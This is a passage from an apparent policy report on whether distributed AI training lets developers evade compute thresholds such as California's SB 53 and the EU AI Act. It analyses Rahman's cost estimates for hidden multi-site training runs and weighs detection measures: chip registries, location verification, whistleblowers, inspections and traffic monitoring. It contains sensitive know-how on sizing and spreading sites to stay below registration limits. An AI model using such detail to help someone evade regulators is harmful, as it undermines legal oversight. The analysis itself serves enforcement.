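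The runs of 2026 have fallen behind the 20-fold trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same rate as for the largest ordinary runs, so the gap doesn't appear to be closing, though two runs are a weak basis for a trend. Prime Intellect had aimed for a model on the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, and it trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in an ordinary cluster.

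The network behind Covenant-72B is also less than a tenth as fast as Epoch AI estimated. The published amounts of data and round times imply about 8 × 10^16 operations per second with 20 participants. At that speed, the network would need almost four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A volunteer project therefore seems unlikely to cross even the European threshold soon without far more participants.

### Rahman's model of a hidden run

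An organisation with enough money could buy its own hardware instead of relying on volunteers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated how much it would have to spend. Rahman assumed that strict limits on AI development were in force, and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such limits.

In the main scenario, each site stays at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which a proposed international agreement would require registration. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, the authorities are actively searching for them, and the organisation can train for up to two years. Rahman then estimates how much of the computation goes to waste:

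useful compute = operations performed × efficiency

Efficiency is the product of three or four factors. Taking many training steps between exchanges reduces efficiency by 2% to 10%, and compressing the updates reduces it by about 1%. The largest loss comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data, which reduces efficiency by 10% with a few copies and by 85% with very many. Rahman compares this to averaging the positions of two hikers descending parallel valleys, which may give a point on the hill between them. A fourth factor applies when one copy is split among several sites, because the sites must compress the intermediate results they pass on.

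A second correction is for model size. A small site has little memory, which limits how large the model can be, so the organisation spends the extra computation on more data instead. Beyond a certain point, more data improves the model very little. Rahman converts the result into the amount of computation one data centre would need to train an equally good model of the best size.

| Target | Operations performed | Useful compute | Equivalent in one data centre | Hardware cost |
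|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

In the bottom row, the organisation spends $3.8 billion on hardware and performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but a single data centre could train an equally good model with 2.1 × 10^25. Renting the chips for that smaller run would cost about $37 million at the prices assumed earlier. Going from the third row to the fourth multiplies the cost by almost nine but increases the equivalent compute by less than a factor of two.

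SB 53 counts all the operations a developer performs, including those wasted because the training sites are far apart. On that count, Rahman's results put the cost of hidden hardware between $91 million and $441 million for 10^26 operations, and between $6 million and $31 million for 10^25. Rahman describes $3.8 billion as the price of evading SB 53, but that figure doesn't use the legal count. An organisation can therefore break the law for much less, though with a much weaker model than the threshold was meant to catch.

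When connections are slow, the cost depends on their bandwidth. For 10^25 FLOP of useful compute, the hardware costs $31 million if each site has 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30, and $2.8 billion at 10. Latency hardly matters, because sending the data in each exchange takes far longer than the signal takes to travel between sites.

### How far to trust the cost estimates

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The scenarios apply them to models up to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. Most of the estimated efficiency loss in the bottom row comes from averaging across thousands of copies, which nobody has tried.

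Published estimates of this loss differ. Epoch AI starts from an experiment in which going from one copy to eight was like losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a single data centre. In Rahman's scenario for matching Llama 3.1 405B, a few hundred sites need more than six times as many. Rahman may be too pessimistic, and Google's finding that Decoupled DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow also suggests this. However, the loss from splitting a copy among sites could be worse. With more cautious assumptions about that loss, the equivalent compute at 2,000 sites falls by about half.

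The supply of data is a more serious obstacle. Rahman assumes that the organisation never runs out of fresh text, and says that the largest scenarios need "tens of trillions of unique tokens". Rahman's figures imply more. The scenario for 10^26 trains 180 billion parameters with 2.5 × 10^26 operations. At six operations per parameter per token, that requires about 235 trillion tokens, 15 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. An organisation would have to repeat its data many times, and the resulting model would be equivalent to one trained with less than 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The scenario for 10^25 needs about 28 trillion tokens, which is ambitious but not absurd.

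The two-year limit is the longest a run can last before it makes more sense to wait and start later with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. The faster these improve, the shorter the limit. At present rates of improvement, Rahman puts it at about four and a half months. It rises to 740 days only because the proposed agreement would slow progress everywhere. A company evading today's laws would have to finish in about a fifth of the time. It would need at least five times as many chips, or roughly $165 million worth to reach 10^25 FLOP, and would also lose more to averaging.

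Rahman argues that a six-month run would still exceed the thresholds "by wide margins". This can't be true of the cheapest arrangements in the table, which only just reach their targets in two years. In the 10^25 scenario, the organisation would have performed fewer than 7 × 10^24 operations after six months.

A two-year run would also be hard to keep secret. The organisation has to buy the chips, find the sites, pay for electricity and employ people to repair machines, and every month adds to the chance that somebody talks. The scenario in the bottom row needs about 75,000 H100s spread over thousands of sites. For these reasons, Rahman considers informants and chip tracking much more promising than monitoring internet traffic. Rahman's cost figures exclude staff, electricity and secrecy measures.

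The estimates therefore deserve less confidence as the targets grow. Covenant-72B reached almost half of 10^24 FLOP with at most 20 participants at a time, so demonstrated methods could reach a limit set at 10^24. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 20 times the record but would require no new invention. The figures for 10^26 are speculative, and the shortage of data alone would change them considerably.

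### What later runs have settled

Dean Ball argued early on that these methods undermine compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, Ball pointed out that a rule for checking large cloud customers would let evaders work out exactly how small to make each piece of a training run. Ball also expected distributed training to improve, because nearly every AI company and university would gain from better methods. But Ball listed several unknowns, including whether a run could combine different owners' data centres or different types of chip, and how close together the data centres would have to be.

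Those doubts have mostly gone. At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B over the internet, Google has mixed two generations of its chips in one run, and volunteers have trained models across continents. But these runs all used far less compute than the legal thresholds. Ball's stronger conclusion, that thresholds will fail, applies more to rules based on the size of a customer or site than to laws that count all the operations used to train a model.

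Transformer's 2025 article took the opposite view, that distributed training was not yet a serious problem for policy. In it, Erdil said that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, and Heim and Pilz argued that only a few companies had enough chips. The article added that small sites would need huge amounts of new fibre and governments could easily spot the construction.

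The argument about fibre hasn't held up well, since Google trained across four regions over existing connections and Covenant-72B was trained over the internet. The argument about chips has held up better. Two years after INTELLECT-1, the largest training run over the internet is still less than a tenth of the European threshold, and limited money and hardware explain this better than slow connections do. But this argument is about leading models. A regulator who wants to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP can't rely on it, because thousands of organisations can afford the $1.6 million of hardware needed.

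Seferis and Fist's method for finding split runs relies partly on the traffic between jobs, and they expected large runs to keep exchanging detectable amounts of data. The experiments they cited reduced that traffic 500-fold. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, so each uploaded about 2,200 times less than in ordinary training with 16-bit updates. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 405B, the same methods would cut each copy's uploads from 800,000 terabytes to about 365, below the illustrative limit of 800. But each site also downloaded everyone else's updates, so with more than two or three participants, uploads and downloads together would still exceed the limit.

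Seferis and Fist's position therefore holds only in a weaker form. Large runs still exchange a lot of data in total, but no longer enough to stand out from other business traffic. Their method also assumes a cloud provider that can see each job's traffic. The organisation Rahman describes owns its hardware, and each site sends less data than an average American household's connection could carry, so no provider is in a position to notice. The two papers describe different evaders, so they disagree less than they seem to.

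Rahman's claim that the gap is real and growing holds for the low limits in proposed agreements, where the methods already work at nearly the required scale. It is less convincing for current laws, because Rahman accepts that the extra cost is unattractive at present, and a company that wants to avoid reporting duties has cheaper options, such as building on somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of nearly all computing infrastructure. The evidence so far doesn't support Mueller's conclusion, since even Rahman's hidden runs need specialised chips that few companies make.

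The biggest open question is how much worse a model performs when hundreds of copies train separately, and regulators can study this before anyone tries it to evade a threshold. The loss in performance from averaging the copies doesn't depend on the distance between sites, so researchers can simulate hundreds of sites inside one data centre. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $21,000 in chip rental at the prices assumed earlier. For less than a million dollars, a government laboratory could repeat such a run with different numbers of copies and several model sizes, and replace the weakest part of Rahman's estimate with a measurement.

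## Finding computing clusters that nobody has registered

If a developer owns its chips and keeps them in many buildings, an enforcer has to find the hardware before counting the operations it performs. The United States has no threshold above which owners must report a cluster, because the only one ended when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. An enforcer therefore depends on what outsiders can see, on what sellers and employees know and, in future, on signals from the chips.

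### What outsiders can see

In late 2025, Epoch AI began publishing a database of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements. Its researchers identify a building's cooling equipment, estimate how much heat it can remove, and use that to work out how much power the chips use. Epoch AI estimated that the first version covered about 15% of the world's AI computing. A small research group can therefore follow the biggest projects without legal powers. But the owners had announced most of these projects, so the database doesn't show how often outsiders would find a site its owner was trying to hide.

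Governments have better satellites and can demand electricity records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) judges that intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing speed of 10,000 H100 chips). Such sites take up a lot of land, need electrical substations and give off heat that thermal cameras can detect. The table combines the paper's untested judgements with the time each site would need to reach a threshold at 40% utilisation.

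| H100s at one site | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | Yes |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | Very difficult |

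A developer training a model at a single site would need about 8,000 H100s to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations within a year, 800 to reach the European threshold of 10^25, and 80 to reach a limit of 10^24. Satellite images and power records therefore have a reasonable chance of exposing a secret site that could cross the American threshold, but they are much less reliable at the European threshold and almost useless at 10^24. A site with 16 chips uses about as much electricity as two or three home car chargers, including servers and cooling.

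European enforcers can also consult the annual energy reports that the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, unless they serve defence or civil protection. About 400 H100s and their servers draw 500 kilowatts, so a site with 800 should be in the reports. Operators don't have to say which chips they own, but the Commission could propose adding that question. It could also compare the reports with electricity companies' records to find large sites that haven't reported.

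### A register for clusters above 16 H100s

Since satellites can't find small sites, the alternative is to make their owners declare them. Scher and colleagues, who work with Rahman at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. They want to prevent AI far more capable than people, which they think could cause human extinction, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. The agreement would:

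- ban training runs above 10^24 operations
- ban further training above 10^23 operations on models that already exist
- require approval from American and Chinese inspectors, present at the site, for runs between 10^22 and 10^24
- require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the hardware limit because an owner just below it can't quickly break the training limit at one site. They calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, about two and a half times the speed assumed in the table. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce.

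Countries would bring clusters under monitoring largest first: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 within ten days, above 100 within 100 days, and the rest within two years. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters would generally have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely.

The weakness is that two sites just below the limit can work together, as they do in Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^24. The agreement forbids this because its definition of a cluster includes any chips networked to work together. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post by Rahman, points out that if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

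Rahman proposed a second limit, on memory, because some older chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, which lets a small site train a larger model. For example, 50 A100s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory, about three times the 1,280 GB of 16 H100s. The agreement's current text includes Rahman's amendment, which also requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB.

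Rahman estimates that the amendment reduces the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more (roughly $46 million instead of $31 million). The earlier MIRI post estimated that the cost would nearly double, but the later, lower figure is safer to use.

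The memory limit has no effect in several of Rahman's scenarios. The cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 use sites with 16 H100s each, which have exactly 1,280 GB and so comply. At 10^25, the limit helps only if the sites have slow internet connections. With 1 gigabit per second at each site instead of 100 megabits, 16 such sites reach 10^25 for $13 million in Rahman's model, and the AI they train is only slightly worse. The amendment closes a gap and imposes little burden, but a regulator shouldn't count on it to multiply the number of sites an evader needs by five.

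### Who else would have to register

Neither Rahman nor Scher and colleagues count the ordinary owners these rules would affect. Each million H100-equivalents could form at most 62,500 clusters of 16, though the real number would be far lower because most AI chips are in a few large facilities. The revoked American order set the reporting threshold at about 100,000 H100s, so the same million chips could have formed at most ten reportable clusters.

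Rahman expects the memory limit to exempt research workstations with four to eight chips, standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB, and computer-graphics farms, whose chips use another kind of memory. That is true of servers with older chips, but a standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s and has more than 1,400 GB of memory, which exceeds both limits. A hospital or university department could therefore have to register after buying one machine. As these chips replace older ones, the agreement would have to cover many more small owners or raise its limits, and higher limits would let an evader do more at each unregistered site.

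The training rules would affect ordinary users too. At the prices assumed earlier, renting chips for 10^22 operations costs about $18,000, which many university groups can afford. These groups would need approval from two governments' inspectors before starting. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but a language researcher would probably not qualify.

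A country that wants to enforce only the European threshold could require just a registration form from clusters of at least 270 H100s, the same as Seferis and Fist's speed limit for cloud customers. At most 3,700 clusters per million chips would then have to register. This would be much easier on small owners, but it would miss every site in Rahman's cheapest spread-out arrangements.

### Rahman's ratings

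Registration only works if somebody can find the owners who don't register. Rahman rated six measures by how well each would work, if adopted, against private evaders and against states. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not test results.

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
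| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Several of these measures work better against a spread-out run, because it needs more chips, staff and premises than a single data centre. The advantage depends on the size of the run. Rahman's cheapest arrangements have 2 sites for 10^24 operations, 34 for 10^25 and 4,706 for 10^26. MIRI's post says an evader would need "tens of thousands" of sites with technicians visiting each one, which exceeds even the largest of these figures. At 10^24 operations, an evader might need only two rooms and a handful of trusted people.

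### Sales records and chip registries

Chipmakers and their distributors know who first bought each chip. A registry would extend those records by requiring owners to report every later sale, move and disposal. A regulator could record new chips at the factory, which is easy because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need.

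The best evidence on what happens to advanced chips after their first sale comes from smuggling cases, because American law restricts exports of these chips to China. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four American prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each case, front companies bought the chips legally from American suppliers, and intermediaries later diverted them. At about $31,000 per chip, $974 million would buy roughly 31,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about three months.

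Other cases suggest that the trade is larger. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, drawing partly on NBC, reports in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 over servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion. Faisal's total is too small to include that case. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports an October arrest over $300 million of servers that prosecutors say went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025. The $2.5 billion and $974 million together would buy about 110,000, so prosecutors may have found only a small part of the trade.

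Sellers' own checks also have gaps. US officials reportedly found some at Nvidia, according to Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026). A company can also lease its chips to another firm while remaining their recorded owner. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A registry should therefore record leases as well as sales, and require both parties to report them so that an inspector can look for mismatches.

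The American response has so far focused on exports. The Commerce Department has said it will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The licences may reduce smuggling, but they provide no information about clusters that American companies build at home.

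Even with a complete registry, inspectors would find large diversions much more easily than small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. Suppose inspectors choose chips at random from a register of 4 million and ask the owners to produce them. If an evader has taken 75,000, as in Rahman's arrangement for 10^26, checking about 160 chips gives a 95% chance of finding one missing. For the 544 chips in the 10^25 arrangement, inspectors would have to check about 22,000. Honest mistakes would make detection harder still, because if owners had lost track of just 0.1% of the chips, 4,000 would be missing for innocent reasons.

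### Location verification

A chip that can prove roughly where it is would make the registry easier to check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, it is at most 150 kilometres away. Replies to servers in several places narrow the area. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer. The reliability of the result depends on how well the chip protects its key, and Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such hardware as "mixed at best".

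This method is better at showing which country a chip is in than which building. A circle with a radius of 150 kilometres covers about 70,000 square kilometres, so Rahman's expectation that authorities could use reported locations to track down small sites seems optimistic. A regulator could locate chips more precisely by placing a trusted server inside each registered data centre, since chips in the same building should respond to it almost immediately. Any chip that didn't respond that quickly to at least one server would need an explanation. Chips in small exempt clusters would fail this test too, so their owners would have to give an address that the regulator could occasionally visit.

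Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so it helps honest owners find missing chips but doesn't expose an owner who wants to hide.

Accounts differ on whether chipmakers could support a compulsory version. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Three companies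 that develop location technology also support the bill, according to Sputnik, and would profit from it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026. It is one of three chip security bills that senators have considered adding to the annual defence bill, which had passed the House and a Senate committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December, so in early December it was still uncertain whether chip tracking would become law.

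The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would do little to enforce a compute threshold. Its central requirement, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country, but not chips that stay in the United States. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among several methods, including periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who admits having no legal background, objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits, whereas nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice.

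### Time-limited chip licences

Chipmakers could also build chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. An owner who hid a chip would then be unable to keep using it, even if nobody found it. Rahman gives this measure no rating, because no current chip has it.

The licence would have to be short, because 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, a day before a 30-day licence would expire. Shorter licences need more frequent renewal, and any fault in the renewal system could shut down hospitals or banks that had done nothing wrong. Whoever issues licences could also disable a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the country that owns the chips issue the licences while the other side only observes.

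A related idea is to allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. Rahman says this would block the exchanges between sites that low-communication training needs. That seems doubtful, because those exchanges are designed to work over slow connections. The limit on outside communication would have to be well below 100 megabits per second to hinder them, and many honest users need more than that.

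Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing such mechanisms to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years. They know of no significant progress since then. Less secure versions could be ready within months and might be enough against a private company.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report a hidden cluster without any new technology, whether its chips are old or new. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 529 in Meta's on Llama 3, not including most of the people who build and maintain data centres. If 200 people know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is less true of a real group because an evader would choose people who trust each other.

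Rewards could raise those chances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer the same kind of reward for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed the bill, but it isn't law. It also wouldn't reward somebody who reported an undeclared training run.

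Rahman recommends a parallel reward programme for training runs. An exact copy of the financial programme would fail for California's SB 53, because the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation wouldn't exceed the minimum required for a reward. Without that minimum, the reward would be at most $300,000, which might persuade a technician but not an engineer with valuable shares in the company. A European programme could offer far more, because European fines for large companies are much higher.

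Rahman rates whistleblower programmes low against states. A foreign government can choose its staff carefully, watch them and punish their families. An American reward is also hard to claim from abroad. Baker and colleagues add that companies will need fewer people as AI takes over engineering work, although somebody still has to install and repair the machines.

### Purchases and inspections

A private evader must pay for chips, premises and staff. Rahman argues that investigators can find such spending much as banks find customers who split up their deposits. This is plausible at 10^26, which requires billions of dollars. At 10^25 and below, the hardware is an ordinary purchase for a company that runs AI services, so investigators would need another reason to suspect it. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as only a supplement, because an evader can forge documents, though each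 forgery involves another person who might talk.

Inspections can confirm what the other checks suggest. Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent: the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. Suppose purchases and tips produce a list of 1,000 suspicious premises, and inspectors visit 18 of them at random. If the list includes all 34 sites of a run aimed at 10^25, the inspectors have a 47% chance of finding at least one. The chance rises to 97% with five times as many sites, but falls below 4% with the two sites needed for 10^24. Inspectors therefore need good leads most when the training limit is low.

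The newest training methods keep working when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. Each site may be legal by itself, so inspectors must also establish that its chips worked with others elsewhere. Counting the chips in a large facility takes effort. EconoTimes describes one inspection that involved 2,107 servers, which would hold almost 17,000 chips at eight per server. Instead of opening every machine, inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers against the register.

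### Why internet monitoring rates badly

Internet companies carry the updates that the sites exchange, but because nearly all internet traffic is encrypted, they can see how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but not whether it contains model updates, films or backups. In Rahman's scenario for 10^25, each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American home connection can download at 310 and upload at 57. A monitor sensitive enough to flag the training sites would also catch a huge number of households and small businesses. Rahman therefore rates traffic monitoring very low against everyone.

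A bandwidth limit would work better if a government could impose one, but it would have to be lower than 30 megabits per second, because Rahman's evader can still reach 10^25 FLOP at that speed. It would also have to cover everybody, because the authorities don't know which customers are hiding chips. This is why the measure is rated highly against private evaders but also as an extreme burden. A state that was itself the evader could exempt its own sites.

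### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, consider how rival states could check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. They divide the problem into checking that declared work is what its owner says, that known clusters do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. They describe six layers of measures, each meant to cover all three tasks. The table shows how each layer would deal with an undeclared cluster.

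| Layer | How it deals with an undeclared cluster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips refuse to do forbidden work | People have often broken similar features |
| Devices that record data between chips | Inspectors also track chips from factory to destruction | Records for existing chips are incomplete |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sealed servers refuse to do forbidden work | Nobody has built and tested them at scale |
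| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report it | The evader may use few and loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Employees reveal it by accident | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A power meter or recording device can only monitor a cluster that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues therefore combine these devices with chip tracking and sealed servers, either of which could be used with either device. They regard satellite images and financial audits as supplements because an evader can get around them, but the attempt may expose the evader to whistleblowers or spies.

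Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent checks each miss half of all hidden clusters, together they miss only one in eight. But the layers are less independent for hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips that block forbidden work help only once inspectors have found the factories and the older clusters by other means. A state that can silence its employees also weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

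The six-layer plan from Baker and colleagues is meant for operations that use thousands of chips for several months. Rahman's hidden run of 10^26 FLOP falls within that scope, but the 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP versions use only 544 and 32 chips, so they could escape detection. Baker and colleagues and Rahman agree that chip tracking and whistleblowers are valuable, but a government that adopted all six layers would still need separate measures to enforce a ban with a threshold as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

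### Chips already sold

Most of the technical checks apply only to future chips. Location verification on existing chips would require their owners to install new firmware (the basic software that controls a chip), and some chips can't support it at all. Rahman's cheapest arrangements for some targets use the A100, which Nvidia has sold since 2020, so some of the chips that suit an evader are also among the hardest to track. An evader could also combine untracked old chips with new registered ones in the same run.

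Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing the old chips would cost $120 billion, based on 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. Buying back only the older models would cost less. Rahman assumes a price of $7,000 for an A100, at which a government could buy 100,000 for $700 million. Scher and colleagues suggest letting owners choose between selling their chips and keeping them in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidised electricity. They also suggest buying broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them in secret.

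A government can begin with chip sellers' records. It could ask each buyer from the past few years where the chips are now and who uses them, and send inspectors to a sample of the addresses. Chipmakers could add location checks to the security updates that owners want anyway, but an owner who is hiding chips can refuse the update. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit stronger mechanisms in one to two years, but only if the authorities already know where the chips are.

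Waiting for old chips to wear out is the cheapest option. Scher and colleagues put the usual life of an AI chip at only a few years. But a chip can stay useful to an evader after a commercial data centre has replaced it, because the evader cares less about the electricity bill. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips can train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as many. A register that covers only new chips would therefore miss usable old ones for several years.

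## Adding triggers that do not depend on training computation

Registers, inspections and cloud records all detect computation, so they do little against a developer that needs hardly any. A firm that distils or fine-tunes a published model may use no more chips than an ordinary business customer. To cover such a firm, a law needs another trigger, such as the model's capabilities, its developer's size or its number of users.

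### Designating a model by its abilities

Under the EU's AI Act, training above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption. The underlying legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model trained with 10^24 FLOP can meet that test. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in an annex to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces. They include:

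- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- what the model can do, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- the number of business users and registered end-users

The European Commission has to assess these criteria together. In its published FAQ, it adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

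The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure as of July 2026, gives the Commission two ways to designate a model. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out. The provider's duties then apply from when the model met the legal test, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify it. If the Commission relies on the annex instead, the duties start only when it informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

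Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities. But in its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted this duty as triggered only by compute until it adopts a delegated act with other indicators. A developer can therefore have a model that is below the compute threshold but legally counts as posing systemic risk, and not have to tell anyone. A delegated act that named a set of tests and a qualifying score would make the developer, rather than the Commission, responsible for finding out whether a model qualifies.

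The Commission also treats "high-impact" as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that matched the leaders in 2025 might not qualify in 2027, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. The annex doesn't solve this, since it requires equivalence to the same moving standard. The power therefore suits a newcomer that unexpectedly reaches the frontier better than a known dangerous ability that now takes little compute to achieve. To cover such abilities, lawmakers would need a fixed test, such as whether a model gives substantial help with a particular kind of weapon.

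Specialised models can't be designated because they aren't general-purpose. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess or simulate physical systems. By the same reasoning, a model that could only design proteins would be outside these rules, however dangerous its designs. The revoked American order dealt with this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences, as Cohere noted.

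A model's abilities can also exempt it from the stricter rules. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP may use test results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

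In 2025, a Commission spokesperson told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should appear there unless confidentiality prevents publication.

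### The scientific panel's alerts

The Act relies on a scientific panel, as well as the AI Office's own monitoring, to identify models that nobody has reported. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 members, most of them academics. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the test for systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes how an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and designate it.

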